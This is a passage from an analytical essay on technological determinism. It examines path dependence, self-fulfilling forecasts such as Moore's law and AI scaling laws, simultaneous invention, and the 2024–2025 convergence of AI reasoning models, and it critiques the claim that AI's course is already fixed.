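In both lock-in and closure, early events are decisive and later arrangements are rigid. Unlike closure, which depends on shared meaning, lock-in depends on payoffs and can survive complete disagreement about meaning. Everyone in an office might believe that the Dvorak keyboard is better and still type on QWERTY because they have to use other people's machines.

The two explanations also differ on what would change the outcome. A persuasive argument can undo closure, but it does little against lock-in unless many people change together or someone makes changing easier. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s came close to testing this, because it had a switch that instantly converted its keyboard to a layout very like Dvorak's. David doubted that people would use the switch often. If they did not, the reason may have been the effort of relearning, or that most people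 had stopped thinking of the keyboard as something they could choose. A study of beginners, who have no habit to unlearn, might distinguish between these explanations.

Interpretive flexibility and increasing returns can work together. Arthur's model takes payoffs as given, but somebody has to decide what counts as a payoff. Sony thought a video cassette should be easy to carry, while Matsushita thought it should hold a whole film. This is the kind of interpretive flexibility Pinch and Bijker described, and it led the two companies to build different cassettes. Buyers then showed which use they cared about more, and increasing returns widened the lead of the format that suited it.

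### How much room this leaves for determinism

Constructivists get from economics an account of when small events can decide a design, which the bicycle case did not give them. Small events matter most where compatibility is valuable and the rival designs are of similar quality, as with railway gauges and keyboards. They should matter much less where one design performs far better and each user can benefit from it alone, as a bicycle racer could from air tires even if nobody else used them.

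But the model starts with two technologies that are already available. It can explain why people chose one over the other, but it can't show whether typewriters or railways were bound to appear. If Stephenson's rivals had won the contract, trains might now run on rails 5 feet 6 inches apart, but railways would still exist. Such accidents, however many there are, are compatible with Heilbroner's sequence of steam, electricity and nuclear power. Lock-in also tends to end when a new generation of machines arrives. VHS beat Betamax, but DVDs later replaced VHS and would presumably have replaced Betamax too.

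After lock-in, the process looks much like what determinists described. Each adopter is free to choose, but none can change the outcome by choosing differently. David quotes Tolstoy on great men whose acts seem free to them but are "in bondage to the whole course of previous history". Ellul would have recognized this loss of control, although he would have expected the most efficient method to prevail. Path dependence therefore counts against the claim that technical merit alone determines which technology wins, but it supports the claim that technology can escape its users' control.

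### When intervention is cheap

Arthur's table also shows how much timing matters to a government that wants to change the outcome. The figures below assume that payoffs rise smoothly between the values in the table, and that the government pays each adopter just enough to choose B. If it acts at the start, it pays the first adopter 6 and the next 5.7. After about twenty people have adopted B, others choose it without payment, and the government has spent about 63 in total. If it waits until ninety people have adopted A, it must pay 15 to the first person who chooses B and keep paying for about fifty people, at a total cost of over 380. Waiting also delays the benefit, because B's total payoff to its adopters exceeds what A would have given them only after about 150 adoptions, compared with about sixty if the government acts at the start.

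Early intervention therefore costs little, but only if whoever intervenes already knows B's payoffs. At the start, nobody has seen how B performs with fifty adopters, and its advocates have reason to exaggerate. Arthur suggested that a public authority could pay to explore promising but unpopular technologies, which would at least provide information. He also warned that once increasing returns have taken hold, small subsidies meant to keep two rivals in balance have no effect, and large ones drive out the technology that was ahead.

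A small early push can also lock in an inferior technology. Puffert describes research by the economist Robin Cowan on the light-water reactor, now the dominant design in nuclear power. The design came from submarines, and during the Cold War the political value of showing a peaceful use for nuclear energy mattered more than finding the best design. Engineers then gained experience with it, which made it the rational choice for later plants. Cowan thought other designs might have been better with as much development, but none received it, so nobody can be sure.

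Late intervention can sometimes work. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects depend on their neighbors not to spray, because drifting pesticide kills the predators. A whole district can become locked in to chemicals as a result. But sometimes the pests become resistant or a new species invades, and the chemicals lose much of their advantage. For a while, it is much easier to persuade the district to change than it was the year before.

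## Predictions of progress that help to make themselves true

David noticed that a keyboard could win because buyers expected it to. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, extended this idea from a single choice to decades of improvement. Chips have become denser, computers faster and factories more mechanized for so long that economists call these trends technological trajectories. MacKenzie argued that trajectories persist partly because people expect them to.

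If he is right, technology can have a long-run direction without an internal logic. That would fill a gap in the constructivist argument, which had relied on single episodes such as the development of the bicycle.

### What is natural about a trajectory?

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote of "natural trajectories". They doubted that companies maximize profit, because a company would need information it does not have to know which information is worth collecting. They thought companies instead follow rules of thumb and look for something better only when results disappoint. For example, the supercomputer maker Cray Research set its research budget at 15 percent of revenue.

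When companies search for new technology, they stay close to what they already know. Chemists look for a drug that resembles an existing one but works better, and aircraft designers change a few elements of the last successful plane. Each success is the starting point for the next search, so technology keeps moving in the same direction.

MacKenzie accepted much of this but objected to the word "natural", which can mean either that people take the next step as a matter of course or that nature determines it. "Trajectory" adds to the confusion, because a person chooses where to throw a stone but only physical forces guide it afterward. The economist Giovanni Dosi wrote that an established path "shows a momentum of its own", and MacKenzie replied that technical change can have momentum, but never of its own.

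He proposed that a trajectory is an institution, like money. People accept banknotes because they expect others to accept them. In the same way, engineers and investors build an expected rate of progress into their plans, and carrying out those plans helps to produce the progress.

### Ten times faster every five years

MacKenzie's best evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed that these machines would become about ten times faster every five years, or 58 percent faster each year. Designers used this estimate to judge how fast their next machine had to be.

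The designer of one such machine, the ETA 10, told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he sought the remaining factor of 2.5 (10 / 4) by making several processors work in parallel. The forecast therefore influenced the machine's architecture as well as its speed.

The forecast clearly made him more ambitious, since faster chips alone would have given him only a fourfold gain. But MacKenzie points out that it also limited ambition. Designers did not try to build the fastest machine they could imagine, because a higher target meant a greater risk of failure and a higher price, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. Designers and the managers who paid them used the expected rate to judge how much ambition was realistic. Where faster chips were enough to reach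 the target, designers usually kept the old architecture.

This is good evidence of how one designer reasoned, but MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the most famous designer in the field, or his Japanese competitors, although he thought they reasoned similarly. Much in this case also depended on physics. If the expert had promised chips only twice as fast, the designer would have needed a factor of five from parallel processors, and might have had to settle for less.

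### Missiles and airliners

Some trajectories continue even though many people dislike them. Workers often fear mechanization, and managers may dislike its expense and disruption. A powerful argument for mechanizing has been that other companies and countries will do it, and that a company that does not will go out of business.

Missile accuracy is a simpler case. Some people thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a country to strike first at its opponent's forces. But many of them assumed that accuracy would improve and that no arms control agreement could stop it, so they did not resist. MacKenzie thinks their lack of resistance helped make the improvement possible.

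The missile case supports MacKenzie's argument better than mechanization does. If a company's rivals really are buying better machines, their lower prices will hurt it whatever it believes. The opponents of accurate missiles, by contrast, never found out whether they could have stopped their development. They might have failed, since armed forces had their own reasons to want accuracy.

MacKenzie did not think every prophecy fulfills itself. Expectations can fail, he wrote, when they meet "the obduracy of both the physical and the social world". In the 1960s, for example, people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, as they had for decades. Concorde did fly at twice the speed of sound, but only two airlines bought it, and most airliners today cruise about as fast as the jets of the 1960s.

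This is a sensible concession, but he still has to explain why expectations sustained faster computers and not faster airliners. The reason is probably that money and effort kept producing faster computers at a price customers would pay. Flying faster than sound took much more fuel and made a noise that people on the ground would not tolerate. If so, expectations help only where a technology can still improve without too much expense or disturbance, and they do not determine where that is.

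### Whose law is Moore's law?

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He predicted chips with 65,000 components by 1975. MacKenzie called Moore's law a self-fulfilling belief, and complained that economists and sociologists had studied its effects but rarely its causes. By the mid-1990s an advanced chip factory cost about $1 billion, and companies justified the expense partly by their belief in the law.

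The historian Paul Ceruzzi gave the law a determinist reading in a 2005 article, "Moore's Law and Technological Determinism". A passage on the IT History Society's website supports this reading by listing the political and cultural upheavals since 1960 and adding, "Nowhere do these events affect the curve of chip density". Ceruzzi later recalled suggesting that "the emperor of Social Construction has no clothes", but said he did not believe this and was being provocative.

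The steady rise in chip density is weaker evidence than it looks that technology advances independently of social conditions. If chipmakers spent more whenever progress threatened to slow, density would seem unaffected by outside conditions even though it depended on their spending, just as a house stays warm through a cold winter because its furnace burns more fuel.

Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, took up MacKenzie's question in 2006 and found that Moore's law had not described a single rate of growth. In 1975 Moore changed the expected doubling time from one year to about two. Memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s doubled in density about every 26 months, while the press often gave the figure as 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every 12, 18 or 26 months multiplies density by about 1,000, 100 or 25, so the law is easy to confirm if it can mean any of these.

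Mollick thought Moore's law became self-fulfilling as companies built their schedules around it, and that international competition then forced them to keep pace. Earlier, if most American companies were late with a new generation of memory chips, the whole generation could be delayed. When they were late with the 64K generation, around 1980, Japanese companies released theirs on time and took the market. The Americans were late partly because they had been too ambitious, trying to introduce techniques meant for the next generation.

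Mollick's history also shows the limits of the self-fulfilling reading. Moore told Mollick he doubted anyone had planned a business around the 1975 forecast. By then chips had been improving rapidly for some fifteen years, so belief in the law can hardly have started the trend. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at Forty*, recalls that others in the industry were also making projections in 1964. Expectations may have mattered before they became known as Moore's law, but it is at least as likely that several people had noticed the same trend.

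In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer describes Moore's law as a management tool that Moore used to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, sell their chips and beat competitors. Intel could not keep up the pace alone, because it depended on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national, and later international, roadmaps of what future chips would require and when. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of Moore's Law* notes that the industry's roadmap took the law as its baseline assumption for the next decade and a half.

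*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel 2004) describes how the planning worked. A workshop on chips with half-micron features concluded that manufacturers would have to flatten the insulation between layers of wiring once chips had more than two layers of metal. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, therefore concentrated on a method of polishing the layers flat. The workshops also recommended delaying a demonstration on 200-millimeter wafers until engineers had tested the equipment for 150-millimeter wafers more thoroughly.

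Lécuyer's account best explains why anyone would promote a prediction. An equipment maker has to start work years before a chipmaker can order the result, and it may lose money if it is ready two years too early or too late. A shared timetable lets both invest with more confidence. But a timetable does not explain why so much improvement was possible, or guarantee that it will continue. Intel dominated the industry until the mid-2010s and then fell years behind its own schedule for a new generation of chips, even though it still believed in Moore's law.

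Misa (2019) looks for a middle ground between constructivism and determinism. He treats 1975 to 2005 as an era whose social and economic structures favored some technologies over others. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much of the improvement came from those structures and how much from the technology.

### Technologies without a famous prophecy

One way to find out is to look at other technologies. If belief in a published law were the main cause of steady improvement, technologies without such a law should rarely improve steadily.

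In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. The yearly changes below follow from their estimates, which cover different periods for different technologies.

| Technology | Average change in cost per year |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% |
| Hard disk drives | −44% |
| Transistors | −39% |
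| Memory chips (DRAM) | −36% |
| Polyester fiber | −11% |
| Solar modules | −10% |
| Polyvinyl chloride | −7% |
| Beer (Japan) | −3% |
| Milk (US) | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +14% |

Farmer and Lafond assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift:

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *μ* + *n*<sub>t</sub>

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average yearly change and *n* is a random shock. They forecast costs from past dates, up to twenty years ahead, using only the six years of data before each date. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as an extended version of the model predicted. Past rates of improvement were therefore a useful guide to future ones, for plastics as well as chips.

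Few people have heard a prediction about the price of polyester. Farmer and Lafond did not record which industries had forecasts or roadmaps, and some companies may have had private ones. But much of their chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which can hardly have caused the price declines it reported.

The study does not show that technologies in general improve, because Farmer and Lafond chose records mainly for their availability and dropped the 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal is about the same as it was in 1890.

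Farmer and Lafond's model also suggests a more direct test of MacKenzie's idea. If an industry steers toward a published curve, companies should hurry to catch up after a bad year, so the effect on costs should fade rather than last as it would in a random walk. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk generally forecast better than a model in which costs return to a fixed line. Their estimates for transistors and memory chips also show no sign that companies caught up after bad years. This is only modest evidence against steering, because single estimates are unreliable and the roadmap targets were more for density than for cost.

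Other research leaves more room for belief to affect progress. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) reports that Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting rules on similar data and found Wright's law the most accurate. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and it was nearly as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

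The two laws are hard to tell apart because production often grows steadily. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20 percent. If production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7 percent a year, and the decline seems to result from the passage of time. If investors then lose faith and the next doubling takes ten years, costs fall by only about 2 percent a year. If Wright's law holds, belief can therefore cause progress by getting factories built. However, falling costs also raise sales, so a correlation between cost and production does not show which causes the other.

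These studies cast doubt on the idea that belief in Moore's law was the main reason chips improved exponentially. Hard disks and DNA sequencing improved even faster, though the predictions about them were less famous. Geneticists did, however, have a well-publicized goal of sequencing a genome for $1,000. Ceruzzi was right that steady improvement does not need a roadmap. But the rates of improvement range from 2 to 57 percent a year, and some technologies did not improve at all, so there is no sign that one logic governs technology as a whole.

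Lécuyer's account fits the evidence best, partly because it is the most modest. The roadmaps may have changed the speed of an improvement that would have happened anyway, and even a small change in speed can make a large difference over time. If the cost of a transistor falls 39 percent a year, it drops about 22,000-fold in twenty years, compared with about 1,250-fold at 30 percent a year.

### Scaling laws and the AI race

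AI developers have had a rule of their own since 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power to train it, roughly as

*L* ∝ *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

where *L* is the error and *C* the computing power. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent.

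Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law contains no date. It predicts what a company can expect if it buys more computing, and believing it does not make it true. Kaplan and colleagues had also advised using most of any extra computing for larger models rather than more data. Developers followed this advice for a while and built very large models, but that did not make the advice correct. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model a quarter the size of an earlier one on about four times as much text, using the same amount of computing, and the smaller model did better.

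Belief in further progress matters more to whether anyone pays for the computing. In a February 2025 essay, "Three Observations", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that spending more on AI brought continuous and predictable gains, and that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Altman was raising money, much as Intel was selling chips, so the essay is better evidence of how people argue for investment than of what persuades investors. Investors can also look at what the models already do and what customers pay for it.

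Forecasts of computing power are closer to Moore's law because they contain dates. If a chipmaker expects demand to triple, it may build the factories needed to meet that demand, and a power company may likewise build generators. As with the chip roadmaps, a shared forecast can coordinate companies that would each lose by investing alone.

Belief in a race could fulfill itself more completely. If each of two countries thinks the other will build a technology regardless, both have a reason to hurry, and each can then point to the other's haste as proof. The White House's July 2025 AI policy, called "Winning the Race", proposed faster permits for data centers. Zachary's article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that technology may not drive history, but "the fact that influential people believe that it ...". This is surely right,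 but a belief can have consequences without making itself true. A government that hurries because it believes in a race may be wrong about its rival.

To separate the effect of believing a prediction from the effects of other causes, researchers could look for cases where only one of them changes. An export ban might cut a developer's supply of chips without changing anyone's view of AI. If the developer's models then do about as well as the scaling law predicts for the smaller amount of computing, the law describes something that belief does not control. If investment followed a published forecast and then fell when somebody found an arithmetical error in it, the forecast itself had probably been influencing investors.

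The best test of whether belief in a race drives a project is what people do when they learn that their rival is not racing. The Allies started work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one. By late 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project for that reason. The others were still at war with Japan, and the bomb was nearly finished. Belief in a race may therefore be essential at the start of a project but matter much less by the time anyone can correct it.

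## Simultaneous invention and convergent design

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent application for the telephone, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the same office. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on this and similar cases, such as Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880. Nobody had published a prediction of when the telephone would be invented, so a shared forecast is unlikely to explain the coincidence.

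A **multiple** is sociologists' term for an invention or discovery that two or more people make independently at about the same time. Heilbroner gave multiples as his first reason for thinking that technology follows a fixed sequence. They are awkward for constructivists, who hold that technology could have developed differently. For example, the world would probably still have had a telephone if Bell had died in 1875.

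### Three collections of multiples

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched histories of science and technology and listed 148 multiples, which are discoveries or inventions made independently by more than one person. Four observers, for example, discovered sunspots around 1611, soon after the telescope appeared. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that the supply of able people changes little between generations, so inventions must depend mainly on the knowledge and tools a society already has. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, but that nobody can know this in advance. That makes the claim hard to test, because a historian who finds no invention can always say that some precondition was missing.

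Robert Merton, a founder of the sociology of science, studied 264 multiple discoveries with his colleague Elinor Barber. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that discoveries made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation". Scientists usually drop a problem when they hear that someone has solved it, so others might have made many of these single discoveries too if they hadn't heard the news. Merton pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

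The Cavendish case is good evidence, but almost any case can be made to fit Merton's general hypothesis, since any single discovery might have become a multiple. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". Merton was more careful in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions. Nobody had yet identified those conditions well, because historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed. He warned that if governments funded only one team per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

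In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the Stanford law professor Lemley (2011) makes the most sweeping claim, that the overwhelming majority of important inventions were each developed by several people at roughly the same time. He draws on earlier surveys and on historians' accounts of famous inventions, including the steam engine, the steamboat and the cotton gin. He sensibly explains that a new demand or a cheaper component attracts many inventors at once. If batteries suddenly improve, for example, many people will think of making portable versions of machines that used to need a wall socket.

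None of these collections is a random sample. Lemley counts an invention as pioneering if it created a new market, opened opportunities in existing ones or made an older technology obsolete. This definition excludes inventions that nobody made, since they could not have done any of these things.

### How many inventions does nobody make?

The psychologist Dean Simonton argued in the 1970s that chance alone would produce many multiples. The historian Derek de Solla Price had earlier imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Some apples would attract several hands and others none. If inventors work independently and make each ripe invention *μ* times on average, the share that exactly *k* of them make follows the Poisson distribution:

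P(*k*) = *μ*<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−*μ*</sup> / *k*!

When *μ* is 1, 37 percent of the ripe inventions have no inventor, 37 percent have one, and 26 percent have two or more. A historian sees only the 63 percent that somebody made, and about four in ten of those are multiples. More than a third of the possible inventions are missing from that record, so a historian who relied on it could easily conclude, wrongly, that invention is inevitable.

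For fewer than 5 percent to be missing, *μ* would have to be about 3, and about 84 percent of known inventions would then be multiples. Lemley might accept that figure for famous inventions, but his sample cannot establish it for inventions in general.

Merton's cases allow a rough check. The right-hand column below gives the numbers expected if *μ* is 1, scaled to match his 179 pairs.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected by chance |
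|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | 3 | 0.1 |

The model fits small groups well, but Merton's data contain far more large groups than it predicts. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same long tail in Simonton's 1,434 cases and in two modern datasets. The most likely reason is that some ripe discoveries attract many more people than others.

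This makes the problem of missing inventions worse. Suppose half of all ripe inventions are made 0.2 times on average and the other half 1.8 times, so that the overall average is still 1. The share of multiples rises only from 26 to 28 percent, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37 to 49 percent.

Li and colleagues nevertheless call breakthroughs inevitable. They searched over 40 million articles for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. For instance, they pair Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s. This is an ingenious way to find multiples, but a search of published papers cannot detect possible breakthroughs that nobody made.

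A determinist's better reply to Simonton is that a missed invention may only be late. If *μ* is 1 per decade and the opportunity stays open, *μ* reaches 3 after three decades, and only 5 percent of the inventions are still unmade. Whether the misses are permanent therefore depends on how long people keep looking, which the Poisson formula does not specify.

### Shared books and changing labels

Many simultaneous discoveries were less independent than they look. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population, as *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts. A determinist may attribute this convergence to a common stock of knowledge, but the case would then show only that two naturalists could take the last step from Malthus to natural selection, not that a society without Malthus's book would have arrived there too.

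The sociologist Augustine Brannigan raised a deeper objection, that people decide afterward whether two discoveries were the same. His main example was Gregor Mendel, who published his experiments on peas in 1866. In Brannigan's account, Mendel and his readers saw the experiments as a contribution to an old debate about hybrids. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns published similar results. Correns, who published after de Vries, pointed out that Mendel had preceded them both. Brannigan argued that Mendel's paper came to be seen as the discovery of the laws of heredity only after this, and that this was what made it the discovery.

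Brannigan is right that the label changed, but the label was not arbitrary. Biologists could group Mendel with the other two men because all three had found that one form of a trait outnumbered the other by about three to one in the second generation.

The objection applies more strongly to lists of machines. Lemley cites a book that names eight inventors of the steamboat, but the name covers boats with different means of propulsion. John Fitch's boat used mechanical oars, James Rumsey's a jet of water from the stern, John Stevens's a screw propeller and Robert Fulton's paddle wheels. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) likewise objects that Lemley treats simultaneous inventors as interchangeable when their inventions often differed.

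Modern researchers still face this problem. The management scholar Michaël Bikard built a database of 10,927 pairs of papers that other scientists regularly cite together for the same finding. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he supplies four measures of similarity and lets users decide how alike two papers must be to count as twins. By leaving that decision to users, he concedes much of Brannigan's point.

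### A census of proteins

Structural biology provides a much better sample than the lists. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database before publication. The database usually keeps the structure secret for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) looked for teams that had deposited the same structure before either version became public, so neither could have copied the other's finished result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

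In a survey, the researchers estimated a 27 percent chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication. The actual chance was about 3 percent.

Five percent is low if nearly every discovery is a multiple, but the figure covers only teams that finished within months of each other and leaves out those that were a year behind and gave up. It also comes from a field where questions have one right answer. Two teams that succeed in determining a protein's shape will get nearly the same result, but two people who set out to build a bicycle may build different ones.

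In the review *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Clancy estimates that a scientist has about a 2 to 3 percent chance of losing a project to a rival. The figure for patents is much lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Even if all these cases involved independent invention, they affected only about 0.02 percent of patents.

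Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer had dropped the idea. If somebody else has a chance *p* of publishing it in any year, the chance that nobody does so for twenty years is

(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>

If *p* is 2 to 3 percent, an ordinary paper has a 54 to 67 percent chance of having no replacement for two decades. If *p* is 10 percent, the chance falls to 12 percent. Important ideas probably have a higher *p*, because more people pursue them. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is robust but "the positions of the branches and twigs are not".

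That is probably the best summary of the evidence, although the 10 percent is Clancy's illustration rather than a measurement. He also assumes that *p* stays constant, but it might rise as neighboring discoveries make an idea easier to see. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance people recognize only later. Few people look for those, so one scientist's decision to give up could delay them for a long time.

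### Societies out of contact

The best test of inevitability would compare societies that could not learn from each other. Citation counts are little use here. R&D World notes that one recent method cannot detect simultaneous discoveries in scholarly communities that never cite each other.

Wars provide a partial test of whether researchers still converge after losing contact. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent. The titles of papers on the two sides grew steadily less alike until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had studied such questions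 extensively. So even the research of people with the same training and similar textbooks diverged within a few years of their losing contact.

The Americas provide a much longer test. People settled there more than 15,000 years ago and, outside the Arctic, had almost no contact with Eurasia until 1492.

| Both developed | Only Eurasia developed | Only the Americas developed |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Iron smelting | Rubber goods |
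| Cities and states | Carts and wagons | State accounts on knotted cords |
| Writing | Glassmaking | Freeze-dried potatoes |
| Bronze | Gunpowder | Objects of fused platinum and gold |

The timing of the first farming is hard to explain by chance. Humans had lived without farming for perhaps 300,000 years, and then people in the Middle East, China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea all took it up within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age. They grew different plants, so they are very unlikely to have learned it from one another. A warmer, steadier climate had probably made farming worthwhile in many places at once.

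The comparison has limits. The first Americans brought fire, stone tools and cordage with them, so both hemispheres started with the same basic technologies. Aboriginal Australians, isolated for even longer, did not develop cities or metalworking. Sparse populations and a lack of suitable plants and animals may explain this, but these are again preconditions that historians identified afterward. Indigenous Americans might also have smelted iron eventually if Europeans had not arrived.

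Some inventions came very late even where people had what they needed. Potters in ancient Mexico made small animal figures that rolled on wheels, yet nobody there seems to have built a cart. Mexico had no oxen or horses to pull one, but a wheelbarrow would not have needed them. Europeans had used carts for thousands of years but left no clear record of the wheelbarrow before about 1200, roughly a thousand years after the Chinese had it.

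A more recent case is the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that the science and technology behind it had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. In the early 1950s, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in Moscow had much the same idea as Townes, and so did Joseph Weber. Many physicists had recently learned to work with microwaves by building wartime radar. The long delay alone would look like strong evidence of contingency, but the fact that several physicists then had the idea at about the same time suggests that the missing precondition was people with the right experience rather than any component.

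### Capabilities, designs and effects

Much of the disagreement about multiples disappears once we ask *what* was bound to happen. A society may converge with another at three levels:

- the **general capability**, such as being able to keep accounts or move a boat by steam
- the **particular design** that provides it
- the **social effect**, meaning what people do with it and how their lives change

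There is good evidence that inventors converge on the same capabilities, at least those that many people want and can recognize as useful. Farming, writing and steam navigation each had several inventors. This evidence weighs against any constructivist who argues that people might never have built a bicycle or a telephone.

Convergence in design depends on how many solutions are physically possible. Smiths in both hemispheres hardened copper with arsenic or tin because few other metals available to them would have worked. Records can be kept in more ways. Mesopotamian officials pressed marks into clay, while the Inca, who governed millions of people, used knotted cords. The microchip also had more than one workable design. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments joined the parts of his circuit with fine wires, and within months Robert Noyce of Fairchild had designed one with metal connections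 laid directly on the silicon. Noyce's design was much easier to manufacture, so Kilby's wires had little future once someone had thought of the alternative.

Social arrangements can also redirect a design without removing the capability. Lemley reports that James Watt's broad patent drove rivals to look for other kinds of steam engine, and that one they designed to avoid the patent made steam engines practical.

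Convergence in social effects has the least support. Soldiers across Eurasia used bronze weapons, while Andean smiths put much of their skill into ornament. The Mexican wheel, like Hero's steam device, remained a toy or a ritual object. Some effects recur. Clay tablets and knotted cords, for example, both helped officials collect taxes or labor. But simultaneous inventions within one society provide no evidence of convergence in social effects, because the telephone, for instance, would have entered the same American market whoever won the race to invent it.

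Pinch and Bijker's claims were mostly about designs, so simultaneous invention does little to weaken them. It is stronger evidence against the argument that, because the bicycle could have been designed differently, it need not have been invented at all.

### The argument that AI's course is fixed

In October 2025 Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work and builds simulated tasks for training AI, published an essay that uses this evidence. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) states that the course of civilization "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. The argument goes roughly like this:

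1. Independent inventors and isolated civilizations keep arriving at the same technologies once these become possible.
2. So people discover a path that physics and incentives have laid out, and do not choose it.
3. AI that replaces human labor will be worth far more than AI that only assists people.
4. So somebody will build it, and the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

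The first step is true of many capabilities, but it leaves out the misses, the late arrivals and the right-hand column of the table above. Even where it is true, the second step does not follow, because physics and incentives can narrow the options and still leave several, as they did for makers of steamboats.

The third step is a reasonable forecast about value, since a company would often pay more for a machine that does a whole job than for one that helps an employee. However, the histories of bronze and the telephone provide no evidence about this. The step also conflates a claim about capability, that somebody will build a machine able to do most jobs, with a claim about social effects, that employers will use it to replace people. The historical evidence for convergence is weakest for social effects, which include how fast and on what terms employers would replace people.

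The last step treats timing as unimportant. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 30 percent chance of building some system in a given year. The chance that none succeeds is 17 percent, and it rises only to 24 percent if one laboratory withdraws. Mechanize is therefore right that a single company's restraint would achieve little. But suppose all five buy chips from the same supplier, and a shortage or a law halves each one's chance. The chance that none succeeds is then 44 percent. A few years' delay might matter a great deal to people who need time to prepare.

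### How independent were the reasoning models?

AI laboratories seem to offer a recent case of convergence. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a similar model ten weeks later, and Google did so in December. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model and another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi k1.5. Anthropic followed in February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

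That is at least five companies in under six months, but they were not working in isolation. OpenAI had announced that the approach worked and that results improved with more training and more time to think, so the others knew which approach to pursue. DeepSeek acknowledges in its R1 paper that o1 came first. The laboratories could also draw on years of published research, including Google's 2022 work on prompting models to reason step by step. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its underlying model had been trained on web pages that may have contained AI-written text.

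There is some evidence that the labs worked independently. OpenAI kept its method secret and hid o1's full reasoning, so its rivals had to work out the details themselves. In February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek and Moonshot both found that they could mainly reward correct final answers and do without the elaborate search procedures that many researchers had expected to need. They released their papers on the same day, so neither could have copied this from the other's paper.

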